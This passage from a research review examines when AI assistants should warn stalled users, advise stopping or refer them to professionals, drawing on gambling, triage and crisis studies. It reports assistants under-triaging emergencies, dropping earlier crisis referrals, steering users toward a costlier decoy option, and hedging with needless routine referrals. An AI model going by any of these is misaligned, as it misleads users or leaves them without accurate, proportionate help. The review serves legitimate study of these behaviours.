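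Results in the other scenarios depended on how good the advice was. One scenario asked people to imagine being a taxi driver who took the more reliable of two routes to the airport, got stuck behind a truck and made a passenger miss a flight. Without AI, that bad result made people 32 percentage points more likely to pick the less reliable route next time. With required advice, the increase was 10 points. The assistant helped people stick with a sound method after one failure. A good adviser to a stalled user must also be able to do this. Required advice also cut the influence of an irrelevant number on people's estimates of daily births by more than 90%.

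But in a choice between magazine subscriptions, the advice made people more susceptible to a decoy, an option included only to make a more expensive one look good. The assistant pointed out the decoy but then recommended the more expensive option.

These effects didn't last. BIT later asked participants, without the assistant, how likely they would be to see a film with terrible reviews if they had or hadn't bought a nonrefundable ticket. The size of the sunk-cost effect didn't differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that we shouldn't expect people to learn when to give up on a hopeless repair just because an assistant talked them out of an earlier one.

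### Warnings in people's own chats

BIT's participants were deciding for an imaginary club. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a two-week field study, tested warnings in 45 frequent users' real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. A second AI model checked each reply for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and possible invention, but stalls were not among them. In the first week, the software recorded problems without showing them. In the second, it put a small label under the reply, which users could click for an explanation.

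Nearly everyone (44 of 45) agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behavior changed much less. After a flagged reply, people asked for sources, checked a fact or challenged the assistant 8.7% of the time in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Challenges and corrections alone rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, so the warnings may have had an effect that a study of 45 people was too small to establish. The study also had no group that went without warnings in the second week.

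Participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users because most of their second week's pay depended on rating the warnings. If they mostly carried on despite the warnings, a user who is making no progress with a flooded kitchen may do the same.

The absence of a warning also affected people. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged," and people reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often while the tool was running. A stall detector could create the same problem. Once users know that the assistant will tell them when to stop, they may take its silence as a sign of progress, which would make each missed stall more harmful.

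### Advising gamblers to take a break

Gambling researchers have tested messages that interrupt play, which are the closest equivalent to an assistant advising a user to stop. The messages appear on slot machines and gambling websites and are about time, money or the odds. New Zealand law requires machines in gambling venues to interrupt play with one at least every 30 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the odds are always against a slot-machine player, while a user who is stuck repairing a dishwasher may be right to continue.

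*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 papers. On average, the messages changed behavior by about 0.51 standard deviations. They changed thinking, such as memory for the message or mistaken beliefs about winning, by about 0.41 standard deviations. The effect on behavior is about as large as the average sunk-cost effect in the earlier meta-analysis.

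But a change in behavior often meant placing smaller or slower bets rather than leaving. Results also varied widely between studies, and 14 of the 18 papers reported only laboratory experiments, many of them with university students.

A study on a real gambling website shows that an effect of this size can mean little. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or roughly an hour of play. The first message gave the number of games and asked whether the player wanted to continue. The message that replaced it added that few people play that many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time, and that "taking a break often helps."

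Players stopped at once in 75 of 11,232 sessions with the plain message (0.67%) and in 169 of 11,878 with the longer one (about 1.4%). The longer message doubled the rate of stopping, which converts to an effect size of 0.42, but more than 98% of sessions continued with either message. In an earlier comparison of a few thousand sessions on the same site, 45 ended at exactly 1,000 games when the plain message appeared, compared with five when there was no message.

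The website switched messages partway through 2013 instead of assigning them at random, but it's hard to see what besides the new message would make so many sessions end at exactly 1,000 games. The comparison can't show whether the advice to take a break caused this, because the new message added several things at once.

*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed more recent studies and called the evidence on pop-ups mixed. In one experiment, players who got warnings while winning made the fewest spins, but warnings during losses reduced neither the number of spins nor the rate of betting. In another, messages that encouraged players to assess themselves slowed their betting during losses, but they then placed bigger bets. A stalled user is in a similar position to a losing player. If people who are behind are more willing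 to gamble, as loss framing predicts, the assistant would be giving its warning when the user is least inclined to accept it.

Reminding people of a limit they set themselves looks more promising, though the results are mixed. In some of the experiments that Bjørseth and colleagues describe, players who saw such a reminder were more likely to keep to their limit. An assistant could copy this by asking at the start how many fixes the owner wants to try before calling a technician, then reminding them when they reach that number. The assistant would have to ask because owners might not set a limit unprompted. In one analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers, only 1.31% had used the website's optional limit. In another study, messages encouraging people to set a limit raised the share who did from 0.08% to 0.71%.

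### Refusing to continue

Some gambling operators force players to take breaks. Riley and colleagues describe a 90-second break after an hour of play, which had no visible effect on the gambling of 7,190 people in Norway. On a European website, a 60-minute break began once somebody had made ten deposits within 24 hours. The share who then stopped depositing for the day rose from 27% to 68%. The two breaks differed in more than length, so these results don't prove that a break has to last an hour to work. In a laboratory study of 141 students, however, cravings to gamble rose after a forced break, and they were stronger after eight minutes than after three.

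When an assistant refuses to help, the user can also easily switch to another one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users, had to block 36 services to keep people off AI altogether. This is the most forceful interruption anyone has tried, but it began on a schedule rather than when a user stopped making progress, and it studied well-being and social life.

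In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 answers, of which none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with made-up ones, and least with refusals, although they recognized that the made-up answers were less accurate. Giving a reason for the refusal, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when people saw two refusals, but made no significant difference when they saw four.

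These results are ratings, and no participant faced the consequences of a wrong answer. Refusals also didn't significantly change participants' overall opinion of the assistant, including whether they intended to use it again. A company might therefore overestimate how much an honest "I don't know" will hurt users' opinion of its assistant, especially if it only looks at ratings of individual replies.

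Withholding advice can affect whether people follow an AI's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or dealing with debt. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's response and could change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI was right. One group received advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two randomly picked decisions in the middle. The study used the last two decisions to measure how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

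Among the 455 people in the analysis, the effect depended on how expert they thought they were.

| Self-rated financial expertise | People | Accepted later advice when the AI always advised | Accepted later advice after the AI had abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 115 | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 340 | 73% | 68% |

The fall in the less confident group could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. Feeling expert predicted who would respond well to abstention, but actual accuracy on the first answers didn't.

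The researchers' explanation is that people who trust their own judgment find it tiring to keep weighing it against somebody else's, so a rest makes them more receptive. These people did report about 20% less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

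The comparison group may partly explain the result. When one group got no advice, the comparison group got a recommendation to switch to a different option, even if their first choice had been good. That could have irritated confident people enough to make them stop listening. The researchers found that the number of disagreements didn't predict later acceptance, but the comparison group had so few confident people that they could easily have missed a modest effect.

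The result suggests that an assistant that sometimes admits it has nothing useful to offer might keep the attention of a confident amateur mechanic who is stuck. These admissions would not help a stuck user who knows nothing about cars, and may do slight harm. However, all the advice in this experiment was good, and accepting it only meant changing an answer, not giving up on anything.

### How often people will listen

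Every warning risks making the next one less effective. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Their results are simulations, with no human data behind them. The model represents attention as a number, θ, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that a user follows the next piece of advice. Advice that the user didn't need lowers it, and advice that prevents a mistake (or would have, if the user had listened) raises it:

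after needless advice, θ becomes θ × (1 − η)

after useful advice, θ becomes θ + (1 − θ) × η

The parameter η sets how quickly attention changes. At 0.3, the value Steyvers and Mayer mostly use, three needless pieces of advice in a row lower a user's attention from 100% to 34%. One useful piece then raises it to only 54%.

In a run of 100 decisions, simulated users working alone got every familiar decision right but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. They got 91% of all decisions right with an AI that looked ahead and kept quiet when it wasn't needed, compared with 85% when the AI always advised and 77% with no advice. Averaged over many runs, the advantage over constant advice fell to about three percentage points. It disappeared when users got 20% or more of the familiar decisions wrong, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

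The model also assumes that the AI is never wrong, which is the opposite of a stall, but its rule for attention can still be applied to warnings about stalls. If a share *u* of warnings is useful, attention θ changes by an average of η × (*u* − θ) after each one. Attention therefore rises when it is below *u* and falls when it is above, so people end up heeding warnings about as often as the warnings are useful. For the rule that warns after every follow-up prompt, that would be about 30% of the time, because 36 of its 119 warnings were correct.

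Real users can't track the accuracy of warnings so easily. An owner who obeys a warning and calls a technician never finds out whether the fourth fix would have worked, while one who ignores it and succeeds will remember that the assistant was wrong. People may therefore notice false alarms mainly when they have ignored them, which would teach them to ignore more warnings.

There is little direct evidence of habituation, meaning that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. Only two of the papers in the gambling meta-analysis followed people up, one for a week and the other for two. On the slot-machine website, 83% of the players who had stopped at the plain message ignored it in at least one other session, as did 71% of those who had stopped at the longer one. So a warning that works once often fails another time, but Auer and Griffiths don't report whether players ignored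 the message before or after stopping at it, so the figures don't prove habituation.

The abstention experiment provides weak evidence of the same effect. When the AI advised on every decision, confident people who had started with a wrong answer accepted 57% of its early advice and 41% of its later advice, though the advice was always right. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It happened within about 15 minutes, so if it is real, fatigue can set in long before a difficult repair is over.

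Elangovan and colleagues' tool flagged 44% of replies in its second week. Most participants thought the frequency was about right, and they rated about two-thirds of the warnings as helpful. The share was highest, at 80%, for warnings about relying on the chatbot for health or legal matters, so people seem to tolerate interruptions when the stakes are high. The warnings were visible for only one week, which is too short to tell whether that tolerance lasts.

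Trials of break reminders in ordinary apps would help here, but the closest evidence is a small study, *FocusBuddy* (2026), of a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts desk workers to look after themselves. Eight of the 20 users complained about prompts that arrived at a bad moment, such as during a presentation or in the middle of a hard problem. Users could skip a prompt, but this made the pet look sad, and one user said it made a ten-minute delay "feel like a penalty." The most common request was for a way to postpone prompts, not remove them. An obvious time for an assistant to suggest stopping is right after the user reports that a fix has failed, and it could offer to make one more attempt before raising the subject again.

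### What a proper test would need

A trial could randomly give stalled users one of the five types of message, or none, and record whether they send another prompt, change method or leave. If people react as gamblers do, and stopping rises from 0.67% to 1.4%, the trial would need about 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If a message raised stopping from 10% to 15%, about 700 in each group would be enough.

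Either number is far larger than the 20 or 45 participants in the studies, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could reach it quickly. The same people would need to stay in the trial for weeks, because how someone responds to the first warning does little to predict how they will respond to the tenth. The trial should also include users the detector wrongly flags, because if researchers only counted how many people stopped, a message that persuaded everyone to stop would look like a success.

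## Whether people do better after stopping or seeing a professional

No study appears to have followed people who gave up on an assistant's failing advice and compared them with similar people who carried on. The closest experiment on stopping was about jobs and relationships and involved no AI. There is more evidence on referral, mostly from health, but it tests whether assistants send people to the right place, not whether they do so after their own advice has failed. Both kinds of evidence therefore apply here only by analogy.

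### Letting a coin decide

Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, invited people who couldn't make a decision to let a website toss a coin for them. They chose a question, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet, and the toss assigned them either to make the change or to leave things as they were. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Two months and six months after the toss, Levitt asked people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10.

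After two months, people whose coin toss came up for change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change. For important decisions, such as those about jobs and relationships, the gap was about 12 points. Levitt estimates that making an important change raised happiness six months later by about one standard deviation, or roughly 2.5 points. The estimate at two months wasn't statistically significant. Less important changes, taken together, had no clear effect on happiness at either point, although people who went on a diet were happier at two months but not at six.

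People whom the coin told to make an important change were only about 0.3 points happier than those told not to. The coin changed the decisions of only about 12 people in every 100, so Levitt attributes the whole difference to them and divides 0.3 by 0.12 to get 2.5 points. This is valid if the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. But the division also multiplies any distortion in the 0.3 by about eight, and uneven survey responses could have distorted it. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six, and people who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply.

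Levitt goes too far when he concludes, in the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting." The participants were mostly young, male, educated followers of his popular work, and some of the changes they considered, such as going back to school, meant starting something. The estimate also covers only people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them.

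That last restriction makes the study more relevant to a stalled user. After two failures, the dishwasher owner is close to indifferent about trying again, because a third attempt is worth only $1.83 more than it costs. If people in that position tend to carry on too long, a push toward stopping would help them. But whether to keep repairing a dishwasher is a small decision, like whether to start a diet, and Levitt found no lasting benefit from small changes. The frustration of spending one evening too many on a repair also passes quickly, unlike the daily unhappiness of staying in a bad job.

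### Giving up too soon

Stopping early has drawbacks too. For example, a dishwasher owner who calls a technician before trying anything may pay for a repair they could have done themselves. There is also some evidence that AI help makes people give up sooner when they later work without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans, each lasting about 15 minutes. Some participants worked through fractions or reading questions with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the answers, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the model without warning and set three more problems. Everyone could skip problems, and correct answers earned no extra pay.

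| Experiment | People recruited | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI help | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 354 | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| 2, fractions | 667 | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| 3, reading | 201 | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment fixed this problem by first giving everyone a short test without help. The difference in skipping shrank to three points and was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in solving remained.

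The effect in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for people who had asked for hints and 7% for the group without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the problems. However, they had done about as well as everyone else on the first test, which is some evidence against that explanation.

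These results measure how long people keep working without AI, so they need not contradict the worry that people persist too long with it. An assistant can make it harder to keep working alone while making it easy to keep asking for help. Someone who stops using it on its advice and continues alone may struggle to finish, especially after an evening of copying fixes without understanding them. An assistant that urges someone to stop should therefore probably also say what to do next. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem, and people might try harder with an urgent problem at home, such as a flooding kitchen.

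### Too late or too readily

Health researchers can test referrals more easily than most other researchers can, because doctors can agree in advance on how urgently a described patient needs care. This assessment of urgency is called triage. An assistant under-triages when it recommends less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triages when it recommends more urgent care.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

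The best evidence on whether stopping or seeing a professional helps comes from a randomized study by Bean and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In it, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and judged what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the people who used other sources.

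Much was lost in the exchange between the model and the person. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, note that people leave out symptoms and misapply advice even when it is correct. The models Bean tested are now old, and better ones are free. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI says its default free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performs about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health tests. But a model that knows more medicine still has to ask about symptoms the user forgot to mention. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on cases where the right next step was to ask for more information. Even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked without recommending anything in only 33.5% of those cases.

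Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, and reported that it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from only four written cases, covering asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in 16 versions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses.

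Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, and 50% of the time when they answered in ordinary prose. However, all the prose errors were advice to see someone the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. Many prose answers also told the patient which signs would mean going to the hospital at once.

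Two further tests used more cases. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three models 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, including 50 that described emergencies (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* used 770 simulated cases to test an assistant built specifically to guide patients on their symptoms.

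| Assistant | Basis | Urgent cases under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 4 cases, 64 responses | 52% |
| Six models, original prompt | The same 4 cases | 17% |
| Six models, prose answers | The same 4 cases | 50% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 questions | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 questions | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 50 questions | 22% |
| Purpose-built assistant | 406 cases | 7% |

The last four rows are the better guide, but the rates they show are still worrying. The purpose-built assistant had the lowest rate, but it did not meet the standard its developers had set in advance, which required confidence that the true rate was below 5%.

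Over-triage rates vary even more. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home, nearly always by suggesting a routine appointment and never by sending anyone to an emergency department. The rate was 95% when the case described only symptoms and 34% when it included test results or a physical examination. For example, when the case didn't include a negative strep test, the tool usually advised someone with a mild sore throat to see a doctor within two days. This advice is more reasonable than it seems, because most people would get the test at that appointment.

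Even a low rate of over-triage causes many unnecessary hospital visits, because most people who ask aren't in danger. Suppose 1,000 people describe symptoms and 20 have an emergency. An assistant that misses 8% of emergencies and wrongly sends 5% of everyone else to the hospital will send about 18 people who need to go and 49 who don't. That would be a good trade for heart attacks, but a poor one if most of the 18 were already about to go.

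### Recognizing a crisis and pointing to help

In October 2026, TIME reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to resources (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The report appears to be based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain. The researchers then scored 25 models.

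When models fully recognized the crisis, they missed at least one of the listed steps for getting help 35.3% of the time. The best-performing model overall, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, missed at least one 15.9% of the time. In a sample of 200 conversations where a model missed a step, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The usual problem was that the help was too general or incomplete for the situation.

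One detail matters more for long conversations. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several turns, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier and then left it out of its final reply. Somebody who ignored the first suggestion may need it again later, and an assistant that treats a referral as a box already ticked won't repeat it. (These conversations were short, nearly all with three user messages, so they can't show what happens after 30.)

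Outside a crisis, assistants may suggest professional help too often. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend for 19 mental health cases, two of which described ordinary grief and mild stress. Many models answered clinicians much as a consulting colleague would, but gave patients and caregivers simpler, more hedged advice. If that hedging includes a routine referral, people may learn to ignore it. A user who has read "consider consulting a professional" after each of eight failed suggestions has no reason to take it more seriously after the ninth.

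### How many people go

A good referral helps only if the person follows it, and there is little evidence on how many people do. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for real-world studies of triage tools and found four. All four tools followed fixed rules, unlike modern chatbots.

In one study, American patients used a COVID-19 tool on their doctors' website. Of those it classed as emergencies, 53% didn't visit an emergency department within 48 hours. They may have ignored the advice, phoned their doctor, or correctly judged that they were fine. In a Dutch study, 60% of people whom an app had over-triaged intended to follow its advice, which could lead to wasted appointments. But that 60% is probably only six people, because the study compared the app with a nurse for 126 people and found ten cases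 of over-triage.

Cotte and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they studied what patients intended to do, and what care they actually got, after using an AI symptom checker. Xi (2026), in a summary for 2 Minute Medicine, reports that the tool reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. However, the patients were just starting to look for help and had not already had advice from the tool fail.

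A referral isn't necessarily a mistake just because few people follow it. If people ignore needed and needless referrals equally often, the benefits and drawbacks shrink together, so the point at which a referral becomes worthwhile stays the same. Referrals are harder to justify if people mostly ignore the ones they need, as some of the people who consulted Claude compulsively seem to have done.

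### Whether help is there, and whether it is right

Advice to see a professional assumes that one is available. DHInsights' *AI chatbots fail key safety tests in mental-health study* (2025) cites a US government figure that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. For them, a referral can mean a long search or wait. An assistant is available at any hour and costs little or nothing, so it can be worth using even when it is worse than a therapist, as long as using it is better than just waiting.

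Ramaswamy and colleagues added a lack of insurance, transport or time off work to some cases and found that this had no significant effect on how urgently ChatGPT Health recommended care. Such barriers shouldn't change the recommended urgency in an emergency, but if a user says they can't get to a routine appointment, an assistant should suggest something else, such as a phone line or a pharmacist.

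A shortage of professionals can change whether a referral is worth making. For the tenant facing eviction, a lawyer's help was worth $10,000. Suppose looking for a lawyer costs the tenant $200 in lost work and has only a one in ten chance of success before the deadline. The expected benefit then falls to $1,000, so the referral makes sense only when the chance that the assistant's help is failing exceeds 200 / 1,200, or about 17%, instead of 2%. The assistant should also keep helping while the tenant looks.

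Professionals make mistakes too. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage decisions by nurses and two AI models with those of physicians for about 1,500 children. Nurses agreed with the physicians 53% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76% and Grok 3 47%. These models are old, and the study treats the physicians as always right, but the results are a good reason not to compare an assistant with a perfect professional.

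Sorting patients is also only a small part of what a professional offers. A nurse who puts a child in the wrong queue can take another look 20 minutes later, and somebody in the building can treat the child. A technician who guesses wrong about the dishwasher can open it up and measure the pump. There seem to be no comparable tests of mechanics or electricians against AI assistants, so nobody can say how often a referral for a repair leads to a correct diagnosis. The $120 the dishwasher owner expects to pay improves the chance of a repair but doesn't guarantee one.

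### A software bug, household wiring and worsening symptoms

How early an assistant should refer someone depends mostly on what a bad step could do and whether the user could undo it.

| | Software bug | Household wiring | Worsening symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo a bad step? | Usually, from a saved copy | Not after a shock or a fire | Often not |
| How soon does a mistake show? | Usually within minutes | Sometimes after months | Hours or days, and it is easy to misread |
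| When should the assistant refer? | Once progress stalls | Before the first attempt, for most jobs | As soon as things are getting worse |

For a software bug, early referral to a professional mostly burdens the user. A student or hobbyist would have to pay a developer far more than the fix is worth, and an employee would have to interrupt a colleague. In the recorded coding sessions, people who left ChatGPT often did fine with a tutorial, so an assistant should usually suggest a change of method first. The results on hints are also weak evidence that an assistant should explain the fault rather than supply another patch. Early referral makes more sense if the code is running a hospital's appointments or is about to delete the only copy of a database.

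Household wiring is the opposite case, although the argument rests on arithmetic rather than a trial. Suppose an electrician charges $200 and a serious accident would do $500,000 of harm. Calling the electrician is then worth the money if doing the job alone raises the chance of an accident by more than 1 in 2,500. An assistant that can't see the wires can't promise a risk that low. The job can also seem successful when it isn't safe, because a loose connection can power a lamp for months before it overheats. A stall detector would never fire, since the user would think the job had gone smoothly. Resetting a tripped breaker once is much less risky, and sending everyone who asks about that to an electrician would waste many $200 visits.

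Whether symptoms are getting worse matters a lot. ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies and failed mainly on asthma, where the danger depends on how the illness is progressing. In one reply, it played down the warning signs partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A user who reports that last night's advice didn't help and that breathing is now harder has given the assistant the information that was critical in those cases. Referring the user to a professional at that point is well supported, because a missed emergency can kill, while an unnecessary visit takes an evening and perhaps leads to a large bill.

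The support for sending people to a doctor is much weaker when their symptoms are mild and aren't changing. If an assistant sends everybody with a sore throat to a doctor because it is uncertain, it burdens those patients and takes appointments from people who need them more. It would do better to name the signs that call for a doctor and say how soon to go if they appear. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the prose answers to the emergency cases made their advice conditional in roughly this way. Such advice only works if patients check for the signs, and nobody seems to have measured how many do.

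## Company rules, laws and the dispute over telling users to stop

Companies and lawmakers have introduced messages that interrupt long chatbot sessions. The ones described below depend on elapsed time, the user's age or signs of a crisis, not on whether the user is making progress. Developers also publish guidance on how their assistants should behave, some of which is indirectly relevant when a user stops making progress.

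### What developers ask of their assistants

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, allows an assistant to politely push back when a request runs against the user's interests, provided it respects the user's final decision (OpenAI, 2025). It treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. An assistant would therefore break the rules if it knew its approach was failing and offered another fix without saying so, but would only be making a mistake if it hadn't noticed the failure.

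The document's closest example of a stall is a hard competition math problem. In one sample answer, the assistant tries two approaches, admits that it couldn't solve the problem and asks whether to keep trying. OpenAI rates this answer as having minor issues and ranks it above a confident wrong solution or a reply that only says the question is too hard. That ranking seems right, but both failures happen inside a single answer, before the user has put any effort into either approach. Asking "shall I continue?" also leaves the user to guess how likely another attempt is to succeed.

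The assistant should also avoid percentages when it expresses uncertainty, unless somebody asks for them. This leaves the dishwasher owner without the number they need. "This might work" describes both the first attempt, which has a 24% chance of success, and the fourth, which has a 10% chance, but only the first is worth making.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits." In March 2026, OpenAI had adjusted one of its models to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats that interrupt the flow of conversation. The two aims are compatible, but it takes judgment to tell an unnecessary dead end from one a stalled user should hear about.

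*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on January 21, 2026, describes the values and behavior that the company intends for its assistant. Anthropic says that the text directly shapes Claude's behavior, but that Claude's answers "might not always adhere" to its ideals. In a separate post on wellbeing, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be honest about its limitations as an AI, and describes its work on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide. Less sycophancy should help a stalled user who writes "I think we're nearly there," but an assistant that doesn't flatter people may still not count how many of its fixes have failed.

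OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also acknowledges that the company usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of the present, and that training can accidentally teach its models something else. These documents are therefore good evidence of how companies want their models to behave, but much weaker evidence of what a user will see.

### Reminders that follow the clock

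OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) announced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions. In the sample message, ChatGPT tells users they've been chatting a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful," so users can't use either one to report that yet another fix has failed.

New York and California have laws about companion chatbots, roughly programs that keep up a human-like relationship with the user. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* gives the example of Character.AI, where people design characters to talk to. Someone asking a general assistant about a dishwasher isn't obviously using a companion chatbot.

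The New York Senate law requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. The New York Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) separately bars companies from offering an AI companion unless they make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services.

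California's three-hour notice covers fewer people because the California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to give it only to users they know are minors. The notice must remind them to take a break. The duty to refer people in a crisis isn't limited to minors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must also report the number of crisis referrals to the state every year. That number won't measure how many people sought help after a referral.

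| Measure | Who gets it | What triggers it | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reminder | People in long sessions | Length of the session | Consider a break |
| New York notice | Users of AI companions | Start of use, then every three hours | This isn't a human |
| California notice | Known minors using companion chatbots | Every three hours | Take a break |
| Crisis referral in both states | Users of companion chatbots | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Contact a crisis service |

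A notice every three hours is a poor substitute for detecting that a user has stopped making progress. If each attempt on the dishwasher took 20 minutes, the owner, who should have stopped after three failures, would have had nine by the first notice. Allan Brooks, who by his lawyers' count used ChatGPT for more than 14 hours a day, would have seen four or five notices a day. New York's notice would have stated that ChatGPT wasn't human, which he already knew, but he needed to be told that the mathematics was wrong.

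The laws are not to blame for this, because lawmakers wrote them to address a different problem. Bores, a New York lawmaker, told Gothamist that the reminder is meant to interrupt people as they become emotionally attached to a chatbot. Lawmakers came closest to addressing prolonged use in an earlier California draft. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, that version included notices for every user and a restriction on chatbots "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates." Even that clause concerned how much people use a chatbot, so it might not cover a short stall.

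### What the assistant can see

The best reason for an assistant to speak up is that it may see a pattern the user has missed. The transcript contains every failed fix in order, so the assistant could point out, for example, that the last three all depended on the pump being blocked.

However, the assistant may not have the whole transcript. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops some of the history and favors the newest and most relevant messages. The user may not realize this, and the assistant could lose track of the first failures just when they matter most. A short running list of what the user has tried, kept outside the conversation, would largely solve this.

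Users may also assume an assistant is confident when it gives no warning, as the field study of warnings suggested. They would be more likely to assume this if the assistant were known for admitting its limits.

About a quarter of the owners the assistant advised to stop after a third failure could still have succeeded. But offering another fix without comment would mislead the rest, so the assistant should still advise stopping and explain why. An owner who knows something the assistant doesn't, such as that they fitted a part backwards, can then see that the advice no longer applies.

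The assistant may also misjudge what the user wants. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation." The owner might enjoy the repair, or might not have $120 for a technician. This is a stronger objection to advising the owner to stop than to disclosing the lack of progress, because three fixes have failed whatever the owner's reasons for trying them. Before recommending anything, the assistant could ask whether the owner mainly wants a working dishwasher or to learn how to fix one.

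### Is it paternalistic?

OpenAI is wary of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. When a user asks "Should I break up with him?", both the approved answer in OpenAI's Model Spec and the company's August 2025 announcement leave the decision to the user. Urging someone to give up on a repair or a lawsuit might seem paternalistic too.

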